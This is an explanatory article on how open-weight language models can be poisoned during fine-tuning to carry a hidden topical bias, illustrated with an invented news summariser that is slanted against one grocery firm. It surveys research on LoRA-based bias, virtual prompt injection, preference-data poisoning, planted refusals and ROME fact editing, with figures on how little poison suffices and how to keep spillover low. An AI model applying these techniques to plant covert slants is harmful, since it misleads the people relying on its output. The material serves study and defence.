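# Poisoning Open Models at the Fine-Tuning Stage: How Topical Bias Gets In and Why It Is Hard to Detect

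## What is fine-tuning-stage poisoning of an open model?

Fine-tuning-stage poisoning means deliberately corrupting an AI model during fine-tuning, the further training that people give it after its original developer has finished. It mainly concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Poisoning a model means altering it, or the data it learns from, so that it acquires a behaviour its users did not ask for. One such behaviour is topical bias, a shift in the model's output on one subject that leaves its output on other subjects nearly unchanged.

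Suppose an investment firm wants short summaries of business news. One of its engineers finds a summarising model on a public website, published by an account nobody at the firm knows. The page describes it as a well-known language model with extra training on news articles. The engineer tries it on fifty articles, likes the results and starts using it. The summaries are accurate and read well, but when an article concerns one particular grocery supplier, Brannock Foods, the summary is slightly harsher than the article. An old product recall gets its own sentence, and a good quarter is described as a temporary reprieve. No single summary is false, but an analyst who reads forty of them may end up with a lower opinion of Brannock than the articles warrant, without knowing why.

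### How a model changes hands

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, most of which are stored in tables called matrices. To process a text, the computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies these by one matrix after another until it gets probabilities for the next word. The model's tone on any subject, such as grocers, comes from the combined effect of billions of weights, so a person who opens the file can't find the model's opinion of them written on any line.

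Few people can afford to train such a model from scratch, so most start from a base model that someone else has published and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the simplest form, each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and the training program adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make that response more probable, whether it is fair or slanted.

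Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a new model as large as the old one. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper method that is now everywhere. They freeze each original matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. Let B have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, but their product BA is the same size as W and can alter every entry in it. However, BA can only make simple changes, built from eight independent patterns (the 8 is its "rank"). Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning rarely needs more, and their results supported this. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, they cut the file that stores the result of fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to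 35 megabytes and matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning.

A LoRA adapter consists of a pair of small matrices for each adapted layer. Its maker can publish the adapter alone, for others to attach to their own copy of the base model, or can calculate W + BA and publish the result as a complete model. This merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model and its matrices have the same dimensions, so users can't detect the change from its size or speed. (People also use "merge" for a blend of two or more different models.) Quantised copies store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a laptop or a modest server. Someone who quantises and publishes a poisoned model in good faith releases a second poisoned model, unless the rounding happens to disturb the planted behaviour.

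People share all these versions through model hubs, websites for uploading and downloading models, and mainly through Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that its hub had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. One popular base model can have a very large number of derivatives. For Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, the dataset *hf derivatives monthly* lists 134,553, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models and 9,564 quantised copies. A more recent Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives a total of 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026.

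The stranger in the invented case is therefore ordinary. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the hub's download history and described a new layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. These models often come with little documentation, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the uploader fills in the field naming the base model. Longpre and colleagues also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that any participant in such a long chain has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour. Nobody can reliably recall the copies afterwards.

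### Who could have done it

Suppose the harshness towards Brannock is deliberate. The obvious suspect is the stranger, acting as a redistributor, which is a party that modifies a base model and publishes the result for others to use. A redistributor controls all of the training. They choose the base model, write or select every example, decide how long to train, and can test the result as often as necessary before releasing it. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) study this attacker in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They note that most earlier work assumed an intruder who slips bad data into somebody else's training run. It is simpler for someone who wants to sway opinion about a politician or a company to build the model themselves and give it away.

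But the redistributor may be innocent. People who fine-tune models often take their examples from public datasets, and an outsider may have planted a few poisoned ones there. In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), this attacker cannot access the base model's weights or influence the training method or the order of the examples. The attacker can only add some pairs of prompts and responses and hope that someone uses them. The main experiments mixed 10 poisoned pairs with 1,000 clean ones. In this case the redistributor and the investment firm are both victims, and to the firm the resulting model could look just the same as one that the redistributor had poisoned on purpose.

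An impostor uploads a model under another party's name, or under a name close enough to pass, and relies on users' trust in that party. Impostors can train the weights, as any redistributor can, or leave them unchanged and tamper with something else in the package. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that in May 2026 it found a repository that imitated an OpenAI release, including its description page, and had over 200,000 downloads. Checking who uploaded a model exposes an impostor but doesn't protect against a redistributor who works openly under their own name.

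The difference in control also decides how much poison each attacker can use. The usual measure is the poisoning ratio, the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples. An outsider has to keep it low, because whoever assembles the dataset may look through it, and a thousand unkind paragraphs about one grocer would stand out. Das and colleagues observe that earlier research therefore concentrated on ratios of 5% or less. (A low ratio handicaps the outsider less than one might expect: *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that success in fine-tuning depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.)

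A redistributor can keep the training data private, so nobody else has a chance to inspect it for poisoned examples. Das and colleagues accordingly tested poisoning ratios of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%, the last with no clean examples at all. The model must still perform well, or people won't adopt it. Das and colleagues assume that a careful user will check this with a standard test such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. A redistributor may mix in clean examples to keep those scores up or to confine the bias to one subject, but doesn't need them to hide the poisoned ones. A defense that has been shown to remove a bias after 2% poisoning therefore still needs to be tested at ratios up to 100%.

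### Poisoned behaviour and malicious code

Topical bias in a downloaded model is a separate danger from a virus, which is what people tend to think of when they hear that a model may be dangerous. Downloaded models can also carry viruses, but the tools that protect against them do almost nothing about topical bias.

Some model files can run an attacker's code when they are loaded. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle, the default format for the widely used software library PyTorch, as a stack of instructions for rebuilding the stored data. Loading the file carries out those instructions, and an attacker can add instructions that run any program. Newer formats such as SafeTensors avoid this by storing only the weights, but pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories from the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%.

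Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with an antivirus program and lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls, highlighting suspicious ones. Attackers can get around such lists by using a less notorious function with the same effect. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, therefore built a tool that loads and runs each model and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. The tool caught 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, among 145,000 models from three hubs. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of those 41.

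None of this would help Brannock, because a poisoned summariser can be stored in a SafeTensors file that contains only numbers. When it runs, it makes the same requests to the operating system as a clean summariser, since producing an unkind sentence takes the same operations as producing a kind one. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that the file will not steal passwords, but it provides no evidence about the summaries.

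The word "backdoor" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Researchers often use it for a planted behaviour with a hidden switch. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged by a security database that supplies warnings to Hugging Face. They explain that the database's backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, the structure of its computation. Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but not its architecture, so a model can have a backdoor in the researchers' sense without a backdoor warning on its page.

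### Triggers and the two measures

The trigger is the condition that switches the planted behaviour on. It can be a fixed word or phrase that the attacker chooses, which may be unrelated to the subject of the bias. It can also be the topic itself, so that any prompt about Brannock brings out the harsher tone, perhaps even one that describes the company without naming it. Das and colleagues call the first kind syntactic and the second semantic. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, the kind of task acts as a trigger just as a topic does, so a request for a poem sets off the behaviour without any special wording.

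A fixed phrase works only when someone includes it in the model's input, so it suits an attacker who expects to supply some of that input. A topic trigger doesn't require this, because the firm's own analysts set it off whenever they use the model to read about Brannock. That makes it better suited to influencing opinion at large. It is also riskier for the attacker, since an honest tester who happens to ask about Brannock will set it off too, while hardly anyone would enter a well-chosen phrase by chance.

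Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of relevant prompts on which the planted behaviour appears, and spillover is the share of unrelated prompts on which it does. Suppose a tester gives the summariser 200 articles about Brannock, and 120 of the summaries contain criticism that the article does not support. The attack success rate is 120/200, or 60%. If 5 summaries of 1,000 articles about other companies also contain such criticism, spillover is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

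A spillover rate of half a percent matters more when the topic is rare. If one article in 500 concerns Brannock, then 50,000 articles include 100 about Brannock and 49,900 about everybody else. The firm would receive about 60 unfair summaries of Brannock and about 250 unfair summaries of other companies. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed therefore has to keep spillover very low. Across 12 open-weight models and many variants of the attack, Sun and colleagues measured a mean attack success rate of 38.8% and a mean spillover of 0.47%. They had planted names, places, animals and years that the models never produced on the unrelated tasks before fine-tuning, so they could attribute all of the spillover to the poison.

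A tester measuring tone needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned summariser also misjudges an article sometimes. The best baseline is a clean control, a model trained the same way as the suspect but without the poison. If the clean control adds unsupported criticism to 8 of the same 200 Brannock articles (4%), the poison accounts for 56 of the suspect's 60 percentage points.

Tone is also harder to count. A program can check whether a poem contains the word "Guatemala", but harshness comes in degrees. Das and colleagues had another language model score each response for negativity from 0 to 10 and reported the average as a fraction, which was 0.13 for the unmodified model. This average can't replace an attack success rate, because a score of 0.30 could come from slight negativity in every response or from a few very harsh responses among many polite ones. To turn such scores into a success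 rate, someone has to decide how harsh a summary must be to count, and a bias as slight as the one against Brannock could fall below that threshold every time.

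## How can later training change a model on one topic only?

Further training can change a model's tone on one subject because the model already distinguishes subjects as part of its ordinary processing. For example, training can make it harsher about Brannock Foods without making it harsher about other companies. Careless training can make it harsher about every company, because the same weights help it summarise news about all of them.

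### Topics inside the model

At each word, a model computes a list of up to several thousand numbers, its activations, which reflect the text so far. The list can be pictured as a point in space, and concepts as directions in that space. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the assumption, behind much research on these directions, that a single one can control a behaviour such as refusing a request. Adding a vector in that direction (a "steering vector") to the activations should bring out the behaviour, and removing the activations' component along that direction should suppress it.

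*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) used a condition vector to test whether a model's activations resembled those for harmful requests, and a second vector to push the model towards refusal only when they did. The steered model refused harmful requests but could still name countries that use the euro. It didn't need training to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, because its activations already contained that information.

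Fine-tuning can build a similar device into the weights. A LoRA adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix. If its rank is 1, then A is a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b. For activations x, the adapter adds

BAx = (a · x) b

Here a · x is a single number that is large when x points in the direction of a and close to zero when the two are nearly perpendicular. Suppose a matches the direction for Brannock and b the direction for harsher prose. The adapter might then push the tone by 6 units in an article about Brannock and by 0.1 in a football report. A rank-8 adapter adds up the effects of eight such pairs.

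*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski et al., 2026) describes each pair as a condition direction and a steering direction. The pairs in an ordinary adapter are hard to interpret because many choices of B and A give the same product. The researchers therefore designed a variant that uses only the few most active pairs at each word, and trained three small models to respond to a fixed trigger phrase with a hateful message. Switching off the pairs responsible removed this behaviour on at least 99.9% of new prompts containing the trigger. When the adapter covered several layers, the models still followed instructions about as well as unpoisoned ones.

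Ordinary adapters are often less selective. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several tasks and found that a LoRA adapter on one layer often shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction for every text, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. After they trained the model to choose safe options over risky ones, the words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Kannada words for reduction. They suggest that the base model already represents the concept and that training merely finds it. If so, a redistributor could make a model harsh with little training, because it wouldn't have to learn what harshness is, but could also easily make it harsh about everything by accident.

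A topical bias also has to work across different wordings, since analysts will ask about Brannock in many ways. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives some evidence that it can. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B to misbehave when a prompt contained a certain phrase about ducks, and the model apparently learned to respond to ducks in general. When they tried other duck phrases, "It quacks like a duck" produced misbehaviour in 23.8% of responses, compared with 17.5% for the phrase used in training and less than 0.2% without any trigger.

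Researchers have found conflicting evidence on how much a planted behaviour relies on parts the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger phrase switches the output language. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The lists shared about three to six heads, depending on the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model from the same family and found that the trigger's signal travelled separately from the model's ordinary representation of language. However, that trigger was an arbitrary Latin phrase. A model has no existing concept for such a phrase, but it probably has one for a well-known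 politician or company before fine-tuning.

### An objective with two terms

Training needs a score to improve. For a topical bias, the general form is

L = L_topic + λ L_rest

Each L is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. In the simplest case, it is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the desired response. Das and colleagues use this form for their supervised attack.

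L_topic covers prompts about the chosen subject, for which the desired responses are slanted. On its own, this term doesn't distinguish a model that is harsh only about Brannock from one that is harsh about everyone, because both give the slanted Brannock summaries a high probability. L_rest covers other prompts, for which the desired responses are ordinary. A generally harsh model does badly on L_rest, so training favours a change that depends on the topic. λ sets how much L_rest counts. If λ is too small, the model becomes harsh about other companies too, and if it is too large, the bias against Brannock may weaken.

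L_rest protects other subjects only as far as its examples represent them. The harshness will probably spread most to similar subjects, such as another food supplier, and ordinary summaries of football reports may do little to stop it.

An outsider who plants a few examples in a public dataset doesn't need to choose λ, because the clean examples act as the second term. If the victim's dataset is good and varied, it therefore helps to confine the planted behaviour to its topic.

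### Slanted examples

The most direct method is supervised training on prompts paired with slanted responses. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first studied this kind of bias in *Spinning Language Models* (2021), such responses were hard to find. An attacker who wanted favourable summaries of all news about a new politician would have had to write them by hand.

They solved this problem by using a second model, trained to recognise positive sentiment, to score the summariser's output during training, and adjusting the summariser to raise that score. The training objective had four terms. Two rewarded good summaries of ordinary articles and positive summaries of articles containing the trigger, which was a name or other single word. The other two, given less weight, rewarded accurate summaries of articles with the trigger and discouraged positive sentiment in summaries of articles without it.

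Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov called the result a "meta-backdoor". Earlier backdoors made a model give a wrong answer, such as a false label for a picture, but a model with a meta-backdoor can write a summary that is both biased and good. This is possible only for tasks with many acceptable outputs, because when a task has one correct answer, any change to that answer makes it wrong.

On BBC news articles, the trigger raised the share of positive summaries from 41.2% to 65.3%. ROUGE-1, a standard quality measure that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. For one story, the spun summary began "A badass lion has escaped" and scored 48.5, higher than the 47.6 for the unmodified model's summary.

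The attack was less successful at confining the spin on some tasks. On documents without the trigger, the share of positive summaries from a patent summariser fell from 83.6% before the attack to 44.3% after it. The training term that discouraged positive sentiment on these documents probably had too strong an effect. Even a tester who looked only at documents without the trigger would have found the summaries suspiciously negative.

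By 2023, chatbots could write slanted text on request, so the attacker no longer needed a judge. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, asked one model to answer questions about a subject while following an extra instruction to be subtly negative. They then deleted the instruction and trained another model on the original questions and the slanted answers. The second model learned to respond as if the instruction were still there, which is why they call it a "virtual prompt". If p is the instruction, the intended behaviour is

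- response to x plus p, when prompt x concerns the chosen subject
- response to x alone, otherwise

The researchers tested the attack on Alpaca 7B, a chatbot fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of these, or 0.1%, with poisoned ones raised the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%. The share was 26% with 26 poisoned examples and 44.5% with 520. A control model, trained on the same Biden questions with ordinary answers, gave negative answers 0.5% of the time, so the slant in the poisoned answers caused the change.

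The figure levelled off partly because some questions leave no room for criticism, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. When given the instruction openly, the model that had written the slanted answers reached only 44% on the test questions, and unpoisoned Alpaca reached 11%. Training therefore steered Alpaca, a rather weak model, much more effectively than an open instruction did.

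With 520 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI but only from 10% to 32% for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was harder to bias the model on because the original training data contained so much discussion of it, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject. They found little effect on contrasting topics. When the poison targeted Biden, the quality score that GPT-4 gave the model fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about him but hardly changed on general instructions (5.1 before and 5.0 after). Later studies have measured the strength of the bias across more models and amounts of poison.

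### Preferences between two answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Developers commonly use it to make chatbots more helpful. The older method first trains a separate model to predict which answers people like and then improves the chatbot by reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method (DPO) that needs neither step. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the original model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison implicitly limits how far the model drifts from the original.

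To plant a bias, Das and colleagues marked the slanted answer as preferred and the model's original answer as rejected. The two answers may contain the same facts in a different tone, so the pair can show fairly precisely what the attacker wants changed. The method works less well when the answers are too similar. It made their models more negative about the chosen subjects but mostly failed to make them more positive. They think this is because the original answers were already favourable, which left little difference to learn from.

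The frozen copy also cannot fully replace L_rest, because the training program compares the two models only on the prompts in its dataset. Plain DPO lowered the models' general-knowledge scores more than any other attack Das and colleagues tried.

### Refusing to discuss a topic

Developers already train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) extended this behaviour to harmless questions about a chosen subject, an attack they call Subversive Alignment Injection. They tested four targets (the Democratic Party, men, gamers and lawyers) on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the poisoned models refused between 87.75% and 90.5% of questions about the targets and under 3% of questions about other subjects.

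Those rates required 12% of the training data to be refusals of this kind. Al Mamun and colleagues report that the refusal rate on Llama-2 7B was 68% when such refusals made up 2% of the data, 40% at 1%, and only 4% at 0.1%. Their claim that 0.1% is enough to induce bias is therefore weak for a broad subject. A narrower target needs less data, as 0.2% produced a refusal rate of 73% when they targeted only questions about the Democratic Party and healthcare policy.

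The refusals can disadvantage people even if the model never says anything unkind about them. In one test, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of an adapter's training data and then trained the model further as a medical assistant. It refused 23% of medical questions when the patient's profile said "South Asian", but very few of the same questions for other ethnicities. In another test, a model with 1% poisoning summarised CVs and judged each candidate from the summary. It rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford University but only 2% when the same CVs named a different university, and an employer using this system might see only the low scores.

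Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusal is easier to teach than new content. They measure the change by KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p and the attacker wants probability q, the smallest possible change is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time and the attacker wants it to refuse 90% of the time, D is about 3.8, using natural logarithms. If the model makes an outlandish claim once in 10,000 answers and the attacker wants it in 90% of them, D is about 8.0. D may be higher if the attacker also wants to control exactly how the model phrases the claim.

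However, this argument doesn't show that refusal is easier to teach than every kind of bias. If 5% of an honest summariser's summaries are already slightly harsh, raising that share to 90% gives a D of only about 2.4. Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that how hard biased content is to teach depends on how far it departs from the model's usual answers. By this measure, a mild change of tone, like the one against Brannock, could be easier to teach than refusal.

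They also report a new "refusal direction" in the activations of a poisoned model, which is strong for prompts about the Democratic Party and weak for others. But they calculated it by comparing prompts about the party with prompts about other topics, so the direction may represent the party itself, which an unpoisoned model could also represent.

### Editing a stored fact

An attacker can also change a model without training it on a set of examples. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They disturbed the numbers representing the name "Space Needle" so that the model became less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one location in the model at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, the disturbance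 lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single location in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points.

They concluded that certain matrices in these layers work like a lookup table. An activation pattern k, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by the matrix W produces a value v that carries facts about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes the value for one key:

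W' = W + u cᵀ

Here c is a list of numbers calculated from the key for the Space Needle, and u is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. For any other key k, the edit adds u multiplied by the single number cᵀk, which is small when k is different enough from the Space Needle's key. The edit has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, with c as the condition and u as the push, except that ROME calculates the change directly.

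The new value comes from a small optimisation with two terms. One raises the probability that the model outputs Paris as the Space Needle's location, and the other preserves the model's general representation of what the Space Needle is.

Meng and colleagues tested thousands of such false facts on GPT-2 XL. After a ROME edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the question. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct. The correct answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the false fact alone, with no term to protect other answers, inserted the fact just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

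ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. If it changes what a model says about the Space Needle, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues didn't test ROME on opinions or tone, but *CounterMoral* (2026) has since applied it to moral judgements. Meng and colleagues also warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, used ROME to plant a false fact in a model and then published the model.

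### What one answer can reveal

A false fact is visible in a single answer to anyone who checks it. Most forms of topical bias are harder to see:

| Form of bias | Example | What a single answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to summarise an article about Brannock | The refusal, but not whether other companies get the same treatment |
| Inserted mention | A summary about school lunches brings up Brannock's recall | A digression, if the mention is out of place |
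| Tone | A good quarter becomes "a temporary reprieve" | A strong slant, but a slight one looks like a choice of style |
| Selection of facts | The recall gets a full sentence and a new contract gets two words | Only true statements, whose balance a reader may question |
| Omission | The summary leaves out the new contract | Nothing, unless the reader also has the article |

*Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, distinguishes censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts it. Refusal and omission both withhold information, but refusal is the easiest form in the table to notice and omission the hardest. Inserted mentions vary more in how noticeable they are. The test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) mentions whales in its answers to ordinary questions when the prompt contains a trigger, which most readers would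 notice at once. But a brand name in a list of suggested suppliers might not seem odd to anyone.

A biased tone is hard to detect, even for people looking for it. Yan and colleagues found their poisoned model's answers so convincing that they had trouble identifying the bias without consulting other sources.

Subtler forms of bias change how often a model does something. Suppose a clean summariser leaves out a piece of good news about a company 30% of the time because summaries are short, and a poisoned one leaves it out 50% of the time when the company is Brannock. A single omission is weak evidence of poisoning, since both models often leave out good news. Over 40 summaries about Brannock, the clean model would do so about 12 times and the poisoned model about 20 times. A clean model would reach 20 in fewer than one in 100 such sets, but an analyst would have to count the omissions and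 know the normal rate to notice the difference.

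## How little poisoned data is enough, and how strong is the bias?

Ten poisoned examples among a thousand clean ones can plant a behaviour in an open-weight model, and 52 among 52,000 were enough to make Alpaca much more negative about Joe Biden. But results vary. In one set of experiments, ten examples produced success rates from almost nothing to 91.5%, depending on what the researchers planted and how they trained the model.

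### Ten examples in a thousand

Sun and colleagues measured the effects of such small doses most systematically. They used 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The 1,000 clean examples came from 20 ordinary tasks, and the 10 poisoned ones from a single creative writing task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned poem contained a planted word. In some versions of the attack the word was always the same, such as "Guatemala", and in others it could be any word from a category, such as countries in Central America. The word appeared once or five times per poem. With four types of word (years, animals, places and people's names), this made 16 versions, and the researchers tested each on 500 new prompts.

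For 11 of the 12 models, the most successful version of the attack worked on more than 70% of prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B, at 57.1%, and the highest rate was 91.5%, for years planted in Qwen 3 8B. The mean of 38.8% is much lower because it includes versions that a competent attacker would avoid. For example, repeating a fixed word five times in each poisoned poem gave a mean success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for mentioning it once. The higher figures are therefore a better guide to how bad an attack could be.

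Some of the models learned a general rule from the ten examples. The poisoned poems about years contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, 82% of which had not appeared in the poison. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. When any name from a long list counted as a success, the success rate was only 12.7%, even with five mentions per poem, compared with 50.4% for a single fixed name.

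Spillover averaged just under 0.5% and never exceeded 6.6% for any version on any model. The baseline for the poems is less certain than the one for unrelated tasks. One of the fixed words was "birds", which an unpoisoned model might well put in a poem, so part of the success rate for animals may not come from the poison.

All these figures are for inserted words in creative writing, not for opinions. The results show that a few examples can teach a model a new behavior for one kind of request, but not how many it would take to make its summaries of news about Brannock Foods a little harsher.

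### Longer texts and tighter tasks

Longer outputs were harder to poison. With a single fixed word, the mean success rate was 33.7% for texts of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. To check whether this was simply because small models find long texts difficult, Sun and colleagues ran a further test on Qwen 2 7B, again with 1,000-word texts, but always put the planted year near the same end of the poisoned texts. The success rate rose from 13.2% to 32.2% or 45.6%, depending on which end they chose. They conclude that length matters mainly because it dilutes the signal, since one word at an unpredictable place in a long text gives the model little to learn from. A hostile tone can affect every sentence, so it may be diluted less, but they didn't test tone.

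The success rate also varied by task. It averaged 38.8% for poems, whose prompts were titles of about three words, 22.0% for expanding a short account of an event into a story, and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. Models seem to have less room for a planted word when the prompt already determines most of the content, although a dialogue task with even longer prompts had a rate of 17.1%. A news summary is tightly constrained, so a stray mention of Guatemala would probably be hard to plant in one, but the model has much more freedom in choosing adjectives and ordering the facts.

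In a small test on the fact-based stories, again with Qwen 2 7B, doubling the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 raised the attack's success rate in seven of eight versions. For a fixed name mentioned five times, the rate rose from 4.8% to 28.6%. In the eighth version it fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, which shows how noisy such small experiments are.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The training method made a bigger difference than any of these choices. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues found a mean success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that LoRA confines the change to a few patterns, where ten examples can still have some effect, while full fine-tuning spreads it over all the parameters. However, they also used much smaller training steps for full fine-tuning, as people usually do, so the comparison doesn't separate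 the effect of the method from that of the step size.

Full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. A redistributor who controls the training can add more poison or take larger steps. Original training also adjusts every weight, and the experiments below on the number of poisoned documents show that it can plant a behaviour with relatively few examples. The result for full fine-tuning is more useful to an honest company that must fine-tune on data it can't fully check, though such a company will often prefer LoRA because it is much cheaper.

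That company could also train its model to predict both the prompts and the responses in the dataset. People commonly train a model to predict only the responses. When Sun and colleagues trained the same three models to predict both, the mean success rate with LoRA fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The rate fell by 33 percentage points for Qwen 2 7B but only 7 for Gemma 2 9B.

### Hostile opinions

Das and colleagues measured models' opinions and gave the attacker full control of the training. In over 1,000 evaluations, they compared five attack methods for making models more hostile or more favourable towards abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Their main model, Llama 2 7B, had a negativity score of 0.13 before poisoning.

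The virtual-prompt method of Yan and colleagues was the best at planting hostility. It trains a model on answers that another model wrote under a hidden instruction. Its mean scores were 0.37 when the training answers were hostile throughout and 0.48 when each began with an ordinary reply. On the judge's original scale, the score rose from 1.3 out of 10 to 3.7 or 4.8. A reader would probably notice the difference between two such answers side by side, but 4.8 is well short of open abuse. The other four methods had means between 0.17 and 0.29.

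The virtual-prompt method's better result may come from its training text rather than the method itself. GPT-4 wrote its training answers, while Llama 2, a much weaker writer, wrote those for the ordinary supervised and preference attacks. Das and colleagues think the better text explains the better result. If so, an attack may become stronger simply because better models are available to write the poison.

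The highest score was 0.61, for a preference-trained model biased against Biden. But its accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell from 46% to 21%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Few people would adopt such a model. The virtual-prompt models stayed at 46%.

More poison didn't always produce more hostility. With the virtual-prompt method, scores for Biden and OpenAI were about as high when 5% of the training data was poisoned as when all of it was. The plain supervised attack behaved very differently. For OpenAI it scored between 0.14 and 0.17 at poisoning ratios of 5%, 33% and 50%, and then 0.57 or 0.58 with no clean examples at all. The reason for this jump is unclear. A model trained only on hostile answers may also have become hostile in general, and Das and colleagues scored its tone only on the chosen subjects. (They could undo most of the biases by running a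 second, clean model alongside, at about twice the computing cost.)

### Why favourable opinions were harder to plant

Attempts to make the model more favourable mostly failed with every method, including preference training. The best method lowered the mean negativity score from 0.13 to 0.11, and the lowest score for any single model was 0.10. Yan and colleagues had the same difficulty and suspected that their models were already too positive to become much more so.

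The scoring method alone could produce this result. Because the judge scored only negativity, balanced and gushing answers might both score close to 0. Such a scale can record a large rise in hostility but hardly any rise in praise, so Das and colleagues may have planted more favourable bias than they could measure.

They also tested another explanation, that favourable text is harder for the model to learn. They measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is to the model. For Llama 2, the favourable training answers had higher perplexity than the hostile ones on all three subjects, for example 7.24 against 5.39 for Biden. Das and colleagues conclude that the favourable answers differ more from what the model tends to write, so training has to change the model more.

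This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was already positive, because a positive model should assign positive answers a higher probability. Both could be true if the model's usual answers are mildly polite and the training answers were effusive. But perplexity can't be the whole explanation, because the favourable answers about abortion and the hostile answers about OpenAI had almost the same perplexity (6.07 and 6.03). With no clean examples, supervised training on the hostile answers raised the negativity score to 0.58, while training on the favourable ones lowered it only to 0.12.

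The idea that the model had little room to become more positive has better support. The news summariser that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attacked was positive less than half the time beforehand, so it had room, and the attack did make it more positive. A cleaner test would use a subject that a modern chatbot discusses critically and a judge who scores praise as well as blame. Until someone runs that test, a company shouldn't assume that a model is unlikely to have a planted preference for, say, one of Brannock's competitors.

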